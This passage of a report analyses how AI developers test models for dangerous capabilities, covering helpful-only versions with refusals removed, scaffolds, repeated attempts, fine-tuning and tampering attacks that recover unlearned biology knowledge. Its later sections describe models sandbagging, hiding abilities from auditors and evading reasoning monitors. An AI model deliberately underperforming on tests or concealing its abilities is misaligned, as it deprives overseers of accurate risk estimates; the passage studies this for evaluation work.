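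The absence of a helpful-only model from the index is weaker evidence than its absence from the card itself. The institute's table of elicitation methods lists helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 for CBRN and AI research but not for manipulation, although another table in the same index lists one for the manipulation tests. The institute could have missed something in Google's reports in the same way, but it also found no helpful-only model from Google in its July 2025 comparison, and Bowen and colleagues had found none for Gemini 1.5.

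### Meta and xAI

Meta and xAI have changed the most since July 2025. Meta tested a helpful-only version of its Muse Spark model, called "Muse Spark HO". According to the Future of Life Institute, it used helpful-only versions to test chemical and biological risks and the model's ability to manipulate people in cyberattacks.

Meta also published separate risk ratings for Muse Spark with and without mitigations. It rated the unmitigated model "high risk" because it could not rule out that the model would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. With mitigations, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". These ratings are far more useful than Meta's one sentence on Llama 3.1 because they show that the decision to release the model depended on the safeguards working. However, "unmitigated" could mean either the helpful-only version or Muse Spark without filters. Meta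 ran some sensitive tests on isolated computers without external tools, so it treated the results as a lower bound on the model's ability.

Meta used the ordinary model and two product versions for most of its cybersecurity tests. It also measured how often the model refused during those capability tests. Reporting that rate is a reasonable partial substitute for testing a helpful-only version, because if the model almost never refused, removing its refusals could not have changed the score much.

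The institute records that xAI ran dual-use tests "across risk domains" on versions with safeguards removed, the broadest description of any company's tests. But the tests were narrow. For Grok 4.1, xAI mainly used question sets on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, along with a set of hacking exercises. It reported no tests of AI research ability and assigned the model no risk level. Removing a model's refusals makes a test more informative only if the test is hard and realistic enough to show what the model could do.

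The institute's expert panel seems to have taken a similar view. It gave xAI a D- for risk assessment but Google DeepMind a C+, even though only xAI had an entry for models without safeguards. The grades also cover other subjects, such as outside testing and trials with human participants, which the panel's seven members could weigh as they wished.

### DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral

The Future of Life Institute lists the elicitation methods for DeepSeek's V4, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max, Z.ai's GLM 5 and Mistral's Large 3 as "Not Mentioned". DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had the same gap in the 2025 surveys that covered them.

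The one relevant result Z.ai published was GLM 5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a measure of the model's usefulness, and the institute did not count it as risk assessment. It still provides some evidence about a dangerous ability, since refusals are less likely to distort a test of finding bugs. There is no comparable result for biological weapons, where refusals would make a model's ability much harder to measure.

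These companies may have run tests that they did not publish. But all four have released model weights, so attackers can remove the refusals. That makes tests of models without refusals the most important ones, and the companies' reports don't include them.

### Fine-tuning on a risk domain

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 elicitation table has no entry for fine-tuning on a risk domain for any of the nine companies, although the institute's definition of elicitation includes fine-tuning. The institute quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to use elicitation methods that match what potential attackers could do. The code gives fine-tuning as an example, alongside tools, extra computing time and better prompts. A company could argue that it meets the standard with the other methods, especially for a closed model that attackers cannot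 easily retrain.

OpenAI has reported such training for its open-weight model gpt-oss in the malicious fine-tuning study by Wallace and colleagues. The published claims about closed models describe only removing or reducing refusals.

Testing a model with its refusals removed can miss abilities that further training would add or restore, as Anthropic's statements about cybersecurity show. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic describes the model as general-purpose and not specifically trained for cyber tasks. Its scores therefore reflect skills from general training, and do not show how much training aimed at hacking would improve them. For Opus 4.7, the institute quotes Anthropic as saying it experimented with reducing the model's cyber abilities during training. Removing the refusals from such a model would make it willing to attack, but would not necessarily restore the lost ability. To find out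 how easily an attacker could restore it, Anthropic would have to train a version on cybersecurity.

### The recorded claims compared

The table covers one recent model from each developer. The Anthropic row is based on the company's own card for Opus 5. The other rows are based on the institute's index, which does not always record whether a version was scored separately. No entry includes fine-tuning on a risk domain.

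| Developer and model | Version without full refusals | Recorded uses | Separate results for that version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5 | Helpful-only | Chemical and biological risks; influence campaigns | Yes for influence campaigns; no for chemical and biological risks |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Reduced-refusal | Cybersecurity; biology and chemistry, by outside researchers | Not recorded |
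| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None recorded | None | None |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Helpful-only | Chemical and biological risks; manipulation in cyberattacks | Separate risk rating for an "unmitigated" model |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Safeguards removed | Dual-use tests in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Not recorded |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral | None recorded | None | None |

Twice as many developers now claim to have tested a model without its full refusals as did in July 2025. They still differ in what they say they removed and which risks they say they covered, so a count of companies overstates how similar their practices are.

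### A close reading of one sentence

A sentence in the Opus 5 card is typical of the more careful claims. Anthropic writes that it ran automated tests for chemical and biological risks on "multiple model snapshots" and on "a 'helpful-only' version of the model with harmlessness safeguards removed".

Anthropic's statement implies that at least one helpful-only version of Opus 5 existed, and that the company tested it for chemical and biological risks, along with more than one other snapshot. The statement would be false if Anthropic had only turned off the classifiers, because the model's trained refusals would have remained. It would also be false if the company had tested a helpful-only version of an older model and assumed that Opus 5 would behave similarly.

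The word "removed" doesn't specify how complete the removal was. The sentence would still be true if the helpful-only version declined one in ten of the most dangerous requests. It also doesn't specify how Anthropic made that version or whether every test ran on every version.

In the card's next sentence, Anthropic says that it reports the highest score "across the snapshots" to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. It has just listed the helpful-only version separately from the "multiple model snapshots", so read strictly, that maximum could exclude the helpful-only version's scores. Anthropic probably did include them, since leaving out the version least likely to refuse would defeat the purpose, and the Opus 4.6 card explicitly calls such versions snapshots. If it did, no helpful-only score is higher than the published one, but otherwise the helpful-only version could have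 scored higher than any figure in the card.

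## Why testing without safeguards changes the worst-case estimate

How far a helpful-only version's score rises above the released model's depends mainly on how often the released model refuses. Suppose a model would succeed on a share *c* of the tasks in a test if it tried all of them, but it refuses a share *r*, and each refusal scores zero. If the model is no more likely to refuse the tasks it could do than the ones it couldn't, its measured score *s* is:

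*s* = *c*(1 − *r*)

A model that could do 60% of the tasks but refuses 90% of them scores 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. A weaker model that attempts every task and succeeds 6% of the time gets the same score. If a developer removes the refusals, the first model's score rises to 60%, while the weaker model's stays at 6%.

### Correcting a score for refusals

A developer that knows the refusal rate can estimate a model's ability without a helpful-only version, but only if refusals are independent of difficulty. The estimate is the score divided by the share of tasks the model attempted. In the example, 0.06 ÷ 0.1 gives the correct 60%. If refusals depend on difficulty, the estimate can be far off. Suppose a model could do 60 of a test's 100 tasks but attempts only ten. If all ten are among the 60, it scores 10% and the estimate is 100%. If none are, the score and the estimate are both zero.

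Without the independence assumption, the score and the refusal rate only give a range for the model's ability. Its ability could be as low as its score *s*, if it would have failed every task it refused, or as high as *s* + *r*, if it would have succeeded at all of them. A score of 6% with a refusal rate of 90% is compatible with any ability from 6% to 96%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both ends of this range for four tests of laboratory knowledge, because Astra refused or only partly answered some of the questions. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra separately, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which in effect assumes independence. The table applies all three methods to OpenAI's four tests. The figures that leave out refusals come from applying the formula above to OpenAI's other figures, and the last column shows OpenAI's expert-performance threshold.

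| Test | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes | Expert level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

The way refusals are handled changes the conclusion on only one test, which covers tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people outside the field would struggle to find. Astra scored well below the expert level on this test when refusals counted as failures, and above it under either correction for refusals. The gap between the lowest and highest scores comes from 16 of the test's 60 questions.

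Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it makes a model look more dangerous as its refusal training improves. A model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of its reported scores mostly to Astra's safety training, not to new ability. Testing a helpful-only version avoids most of the guesswork about what a model can do, because that version answers the questions.

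### Why every result is a lower bound

The worst case on a given test is the highest score that any attacker could reach with the model by any method. The attacker might jailbreak the model, fine-tune it, connect it to better tools or try many times. Testers can try only some of these methods, so each result is a lower bound on the worst case. If one method reaches 40%, the worst case is at least 40%, and trying another method can raise that estimate but not lower it.

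A helpful-only test usually raises the bound because it adds a method most attackers would want, getting the model to stop refusing. In the earlier example, the best known score rises from 6% to 60%. The bound changes little when the released model rarely refuses. OpenAI gave both the released Astra and a helpful-only version several new tests related to advanced biological design. The released model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35 on predicting how mutations change the function of a human protein. On predicting how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, they scored 0.42 and 0.45. Such small differences could be due to chance or to slight damage from the compliance training. For the protein test, OpenAI put the higher score in its results table, which is the right choice for a lower bound.

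However, the helpful-only score is not an upper bound on ability, because other things besides refusals can lower a score. OpenAI acknowledges that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out abilities that its tests of Astra missed. Astra could also underperform undetected when OpenAI instructed it to, so a low score might not reflect ability even when the model doesn't refuse.

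Two assessments of Astra's hacking skills show how much results can depend on the test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by Irregular, a security company that tested the model before release, found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", meaning systems with strong defences. In its own expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could break out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. The companies may have used different targets or meant different things by "hardened". Even so, anyone who had treated Irregular's result as the upper limit of Astra's abilities would have underestimated the model.

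A test score can also overstate the ability it is supposed to measure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one it recalled from its training. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built another test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did far better than its predecessor. Without the second test, the perfect score would have been weak evidence of Astra's ability to attack unfamiliar software.

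### Four combinations of ability and refusal

Developers can release a model through an API, an online service that lets customers send requests while the weights stay on the company's servers, or by publishing the weights. Bowen and colleagues work out what each combination of dangerous ability and refusal strength implies for both kinds of release.

| Ability without refusals | Released model's behaviour | Release through an API | Release of the weights |
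|---|---|---|---|
| Not dangerous | Refuses reliably | Likely safe | Likely safe |
| Not dangerous | Often complies | May be safe, but the developer needs stronger safeguards for future models | May be safe, with the same warning about future models |
| Dangerous | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions and well-protected weights | Unsafe |
| Dangerous | Often complies | Unsafe until the developer strengthens the safeguards | Unsafe |

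For a decision about publishing weights, the table's second column hardly matters, because anyone who downloads them can remove the refusals.

For a model offered through an API, both columns matter, and so does what the API lets customers do. Bowen and colleagues would allow a company to offer a dangerous model through a restricted service if the model reliably refuses harmful requests. But they want highly reliable safeguards before the company lets customers fine-tune it, because fine-tuning could remove the refusals.

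Sorting models this way requires cut-offs for "dangerous" and "reliably", and the results can depend heavily on them. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a shorter version of their argument, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrated the scheme on four closed models with cut-offs of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, both of which they called arbitrary. The "not dangerous" rows are also less certain than they look, because testers may have missed an ability the model has. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin. The margin should be wider for open weights, which a developer cannot recall.

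### Inability and safeguards as arguments for release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. A developer can base one on an inability argument, that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried, or on a safeguard argument, that the model might be able to cause the harm but the safeguards will prevent it. Bowen and colleagues call the second kind a "control" or "trustworthiness" argument.

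A low score from the released model is weak evidence that it lacks a capability, because a capable model that refuses nine tasks in ten can score 6%. Low scores are much stronger evidence when they come from a helpful-only version, provided that it really complies and scores far enough below the threshold to allow for imperfect testing.

Once a helpful-only version reaches a capability threshold, the inability argument fails and the release has to depend on the safeguards. The helpful-only result then helps set the standard for those safeguards by indicating which harmful tasks they have to block and how much damage a single failure could do. Versions without safeguards are also useful for testing the defences. Anthropic gave government testers versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded, so they could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against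 stronger defences.

Developers often use both arguments for the same model, at different thresholds or for different kinds of harm.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes biological tests on a helpful-only version of ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI made this version with custom post-training. It scored higher than the other models in the comparison at fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, but below the median expert's 42%. Seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity spent three to five hours each with it. They reported that it could compress days of research into minutes, but also gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

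OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this threshold, but it applied the corresponding safeguards because earlier models had come close and this one was slightly more capable. Fortune (2025) quotes Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that releasing the model without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible", although he could not say for sure that it could enable a novice to do such harm. The helpful-only tests had left too little margin to argue that the model was unable to give a novice that help.

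For the higher Critical threshold, which concerns help with developing new threats, OpenAI could still argue that the model lacked the capability. Outside experts worked with the pre-mitigation model and found that it offered no significant help beyond existing resources in designing new, feasible and dangerous threats.

**Mythos 5, June 2026.** Anthropic (2026) used an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5 for expert red-teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests related to known biological weapons. Its lower threshold, CB-1, concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not fully confident whether Mythos 5 had crossed this threshold, but treated it as if it had. For CB-1, the release therefore depended on safeguards, including classifiers, limits on who could be exempt from them,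 and protection against weight theft.

Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 was not capable enough to cross the higher threshold, CB-2, but it argued this less confidently than before. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon. Some evidence suggested that Mythos 5 could do this. Six teams used it in an exercise on protecting crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the teams included plant-disease specialists, but two of the three teams without specialists did better than every team that had them. However, in a trial on planning a catastrophic biological attack, none of the five teams produced a plan free of critical gaps.

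Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and improve its chances of success. It relied both on the model falling short of CB-2 and on the biology classifiers in Fable 5, the public version. But it thought a highly sophisticated state attacker making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights.

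**GPT-6 Astra, September 2026.** In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it already could not argue that the model lacked that level of ability. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. The benchmark results it published that day came from a version with the access that OpenAI gives approved users for defensive security work, which it did not call helpful-only. A low score from that version might have understated the model's ability because of refusals. But OpenAI had found enough ability to place the model above the threshold, and removing any remaining refusals would not change that conclusion.

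OpenAI then required its safeguards to stop malicious users from using Astra for the exploits and attacks that the threshold describes. The safeguards must also contain harmful actions that Astra might take without a malicious user, a risk that capability tests alone cannot measure. As evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

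If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would get through at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, OpenAI chose the test prompts to be difficult, and Astra's classifiers provide further protection. But for a model that can break into hardened systems, stopping 91.5% of attempts would not be nearly enough without that further protection.

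For biology, OpenAI treated Astra as High but not Critical. It therefore kept the safeguards for known threats and relied on the model's inability to help with new ones. None of OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical threshold produced a score above the level it had set, including the tests it also ran on a helpful-only version.

### Whether the result exaggerates the risk of a guarded API

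A developer would be largely right to object that a helpful-only score exaggerates the risk from a closed model's ordinary customers, who cannot use that version. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as the older Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers block. Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher on tests of skills such as exploit development, so its scores would greatly overstate what most users could do with Fable 5.

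Overstating the risk can also lead a company to add restrictions that block people with good reasons to use the model. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended, including for people doing defensive security work.

Bowen and colleagues reply that developers need to prepare for the worst case even if attackers are very unlikely to get past the safeguards. The risk from an API with safeguards depends on the chance that someone gets past them and on the harm they could then do. Tests with the safeguards on help estimate the chance, and tests without them help estimate the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of that happening may be acceptable if the model can only repeat textbook material, but not if it could guide a novice through making a weapon.

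The objection is a poor reason to skip the test, though it is a good reason not to present a helpful-only score as the product's risk. It does not apply if someone steals the model, because the thief can run it without the API.

### Whether one sufficient argument is enough

A developer might also argue that it can stop testing once it has one convincing safety case. A model that can't cause the harm doesn't need to refuse, and reliable safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it. Bowen and colleagues read Anthropic's early reports as relying mainly on inability, and Google's as relying on refusals.

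They reply that evaluations should also inform a developer's longer-term strategy. Testing the refusals of a harmless model shows whether the same safeguards might work on a more capable successor. A developer can also plan better for a failure of the safeguards if it has tested what a well-guarded model is able to do.

This reply is more convincing for a developer that relies on safeguards than for one that relies on its model's inability to do serious harm. If helpful-only tests put a model far below every threshold, measuring its refusals adds little to the decision about that model, though it may benefit later ones. But a developer cannot judge whether its safeguards are strong enough without knowing what they have to prevent. A failure rate of 8.5% might be tolerable for a model that can do little damage but disastrous for one that can attack hardened systems.

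Another, simpler reason to do both tests is that either argument could be wrong. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is more dangerous than the tests suggest, and a 10% chance that its safeguards will fail. Serious misuse requires both, so the combined chance is 1% if the two errors are independent. A developer that relied on one argument alone would be accepting a 10% risk. The errors may well be linked, because a new prompting technique could both get past the refusals and bring out abilities the testers missed. The combined chance would then be higher than 1%, but no higher than 10%.

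## Why a model that does not refuse can still be underestimated

A helpful-only version can answer every question in a test and still perform well below what an attacker could get from the model. Leftover refusals and damage from the compliance training explain part of the gap. Most of the rest depends on which tools and software the testers gave the model, how many attempts they allowed, what form of answer they accepted, and whether they trained the model on that kind of task. A model may also underperform on purpose.

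*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects three cases in which someone else's test, or a different way of counting, gave a much higher score than the original. Stein-Perlman calls the examples cherry-picked, because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The cases date from 2024 and 2025 and involve models that developers have long since replaced.

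### Tools, agent software and answer formats

The biggest jump was in a cybersecurity test, where the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo rose from 5% to 100%. The test was the "Buffer Overflow" part of CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests Meta published in 2024. The model receives the source code of a small program and has to find an input that exploits a memory flaw and makes the program print a score it could never print in normal use. Meta's researchers required each model to reply in a fixed data format that contained only the answer, with no reasoning, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 5%. From low scores like this across the set, the researchers concluded that language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence.

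Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought this setup was unrealistically difficult and reran the tests with Naptime, their own agent software. Agent software, also called a scaffold, passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. Naptime let a model reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger, for up to 16 steps. It then checked automatically whether the attack had worked.

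| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Most of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement came from Naptime, which raised its score on a single attempt from 0.02 to 0.71, and the rest came from extra attempts. With the original prompt, extra attempts helped much less, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at around 0.50 because every success was only a partial solution. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from Naptime. Glazunov and Brand suggest that a model must already have some skill to use several tools in sequence, so a test with good tools can still distinguish weak models from strong ones.

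The wording of the instructions mattered too. The original prompt did not say that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so to Naptime's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

None of this made GPT-4 Turbo dangerous. Glazunov and Brand thought such tools still needed substantial progress before they would affect security researchers' daily work. Stein-Perlman agrees that the model was not dangerous, but says Meta's tests could not have shown this. In a longer post, *New website analyzing AI companies model evals*, he adds that Meta listed the lack of tools and reasoning as a limitation in CyberSecEval 3, then used the same method.

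A higher score can also come from a fault in the test. On a harder part of CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo reached 0.76 over 20 attempts with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an unintended, much easier way to crash. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55.

Agent software made a similar difference to a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a chip. According to a passage of the system card that thezvi quotes, Opus 4.6 made the kernel 427 times faster with a new scaffold, more than double the result with Anthropic's standard setup. The standard result must therefore have been below 214. Anthropic's threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work, so of the two setups, only the new scaffold got the model past it.

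Testers sometimes leave out tools for good reasons. Stein-Perlman notes that Google blocked internet access during hacking exercises for Gemini 2.5 Pro as a security precaution. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet that it ran a set of biology questions without search or bioinformatics software. Attackers would normally have these tools, so such results underestimate what they could do with the model.

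Formatting failures also lower scores. Suppose a model answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, but writes ten of those answers in a form the grading program cannot read. It scores 30%, although an attacker could use all 40 answers.

### How the number of attempts changes a score

Testers use pass@*k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then:

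pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten times in a row, so its pass@10 is about 65%.

This calculation works for one task at a time, and applying it to an average over many tasks can be misleading. If a model averages 10% because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, its pass@10 is still 10%. Testers therefore have to run the extra attempts to find out how much they help. A short run of failures also proves little, since a model that fails ten independent attempts could still have a success rate of up to about 26% (at 95% confidence).

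The choice of *k* matters for one of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results, on a task that required writing code to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. The model reached the required quality in 4 of 30 trials (13%), below Anthropic's 20% threshold. At the observed rate, it would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 76% of the time.

Which of these figures matters depends on whether the user can tell which attempt succeeded. A hacker can try one exploit after another until one works. Someone following a model's laboratory plan might need weeks to discover that it was wrong, so ten plans with one good one are much less useful than ten exploits with one that works.

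Stein-Perlman criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for allowing only one attempt on AI research tasks, since people can often try several times and keep the best output. He acknowledges that a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees with him. Anthropic once planned to allow ten attempts, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time could probably be improved easily to succeed much more often. On that reasoning, pass@10, the rate at which a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts, is an early warning of what the model could do after a little more work.

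Stein-Perlman's second case shows how much a score can depend on the number of attempts allowed. He says Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 after recalculating to allow several attempts. He does not say how many, but eight would be enough if the score were a simple success rate and the attempts were independent.

The third case, which is harder to interpret, involves RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks, on a scale where 0 is the solution the model starts with and 1 is an expert's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.24. Stein-Perlman reports that its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6, scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it and 0.51 when METR did. If the scores are comparable, using METR's setup raised the score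 far more than using the newer model did.

However, Anthropic states in the card that differences in infrastructure prevent a direct comparison between its scores and METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic's elicitation was worse, but admits that METR's way of reporting results seems complicated and that he has not investigated it. For example, METR might have counted the best of several attempts. The gap is a good reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation, but it is weak evidence about how much ability Anthropic's tests missed.

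### What fine-tuning can bring out

Better tools and prompts may not reveal a model's full ability if it has never learned to use its knowledge for the kind of task being tested. Fine-tuning on examples of the task can correct this. To find out how well that works, researchers need a model with a hidden ability of known strength.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. For example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters wrote code as badly as the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password, as a tester would have to. They repeated the experiment for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code.

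On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because each answer contains so little information. Training on one locked subject also tended to unlock the others, even when each had its own password, but training on subjects that were not locked was not very effective. A developer that fine-tunes only on harmless tasks might therefore miss an ability that stays hidden on dangerous ones.

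The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their true ability, no matter how many examples they were trained on. They point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the model was fine-tuned on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem will get worse if models become better than the people who write the examples.

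Reinforcement learning can avoid this problem, since testers only have to recognise a good answer, not write one. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining mistakes, but worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia, because it so rarely produced a correct solution that there was little to reward.

These locks were artificial, and one that arose naturally might be harder to remove. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models to do the tasks well with the password, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. They also tested small models that had learned the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but it still worked.

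### Evidence from tampering with models

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared fine-tuning with prompting on models that had supposedly lost an ability. They tried to remove knowledge of biology that could help with weapons from Llama 3 8B, using eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a subject. They tested 65 models, including copies from different stages of training and one model from earlier research. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes a model's weights or internal activity.

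The original Llama model answered 70% of multiple-choice biology questions correctly. After the most successful unlearning method, it scored 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. Anyone who had tested the model only with prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the research team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning is therefore useful even for a closed model whose customers can only send prompts, because it gives a cautious estimate of what people might achieve with jailbreaks not yet invented.

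One unlearning method resisted most of the fine-tuning, and its model scored only 36% after the strongest attack. But the method damaged the model so badly that it struggled to write fluently, so the resistance was of little practical use.

Most of the biology knowledge was probably still in the models before fine-tuning. Some of the training material consisted of biology papers, so fine-tuning could have taught the models the subject again. But a single update to the weights, using 64 examples, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods, and it is hard to see how a model could learn that much of a field from so little.

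Fine-tuning did not always do better than prompt attacks. On the original Llama model, which had nothing to recover, the best prompt attack raised the score from 70% to 75%, while the best tampering attack raised it only to 71%. Testers therefore need both kinds of attack. All of these models came from one small Llama model, and Che and colleagues caution that others may behave differently.

*TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit that combines tampering attacks, proposed defences and standard tests, makes such comparisons easier to repeat. It measures a tampered model's general ability as well as its willingness to comply, so researchers can tell whether the attack made the model less capable.

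An attacker could use fine-tuning to recover a model's hidden knowledge, and longer training can also teach the model skills it never had. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on risk domains before releasing it for this second reason. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their experiments do not measure gains from learning new skills or from using tools.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test. Greenblatt and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A developer could train a model to hide its abilities from auditors, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions. Or a model with goals of its own could recognise a test and do badly to appear safe. Removing refusals does not rule out either, because a sandbagging model still answers, only less well than it could.

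When Anthropic checked 1,000 Opus 4.6 transcripts, some from a helpful-only snapshot, it also looked for sandbagging. A researcher reviewed every transcript in which the grading model flagged any sign of sandbagging, or which scored at least 3 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging. It also examined tests on which later snapshots did much worse than earlier ones, and thezvi reports that it found nothing seriously wrong.

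Finding no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts would mean, with 95% confidence, that it occurred in fewer than about 0.3% of transcripts, provided the grader missed no cases. The grader could catch a model that wrote about failing on purpose or made an obviously deliberate mistake, but it could not tell whether a plausible wrong answer was intentional. Anthropic acknowledged that sufficiently subtle sandbagging could easily have escaped the check if the model never put it into words.

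A model's written reasoning may not reveal sandbagging either. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported this for GPT-6 Astra in tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring.

Even a model that hides its reasoning would have to keep its scores consistent to avoid detection. Thezvi suggests comparing results on dangerous tasks with results on harmless tasks that draw on some of the same skills. Opus 4.6 scored 60% on a test of creative biology, up from 52% for Opus 4.5, and thezvi found it suspicious that its scores on dangerous biology had not risen similarly. Leftover refusals or tests that had become too easy could also explain that pattern. The comparison is still an easy way to decide which results to investigate, and fine-tuning on good answers could then show whether the model had been holding back.

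### Costs and safety margins

Developers have reasons to limit how much elicitation they do. Thirty attempts cost about thirty times as much as one, and skilled engineers need time to build good agent software. Fine-tuning for a weapons test requires correct examples, which only a few experts could write and which would be dangerous to keep. Stein-Perlman accepts that better elicitation is costly, but he thinks companies could easily explain how they interpret the results they have.

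The tests he criticised were careful in some respects. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used a helpful-only version in biology when one was available. It also gave the model tools, revised its prompts after studying failures, and took the best of several answers.

Developers can also allow for abilities their tests miss by setting their thresholds low. Anthropic's warning level for automating AI research, for example, was success on half of a set of difficult software tasks, a much lower level of ability than replacing a researcher would take. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 23%. In biology, Anthropic asked people to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and those who used the model with its safeguards removed scored about 2.1 times as high as those who worked without it. Anthropic judged that an improvement of up to 2.8 times in a realistic trial would keep the risk acceptable. It used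 a similar limit for this written exercise, although a written plan leaves out practical obstacles such as getting materials.

Whether such margins are wide enough depends on how much ability the tests missed. METR's RE-Bench score for Sonnet 3.6 was 2.4 times Anthropic's. An increase of that size would take Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 23% to about 56% on the software tasks, which is over the threshold. The margin in the biology trial was narrower, and an increase of a third would have eliminated it. However, participants had 12 hours with the model and could use any software they liked, so they did much of the elicitation themselves. The trial probably missed less ability than an automated test with a fixed prompt would have.

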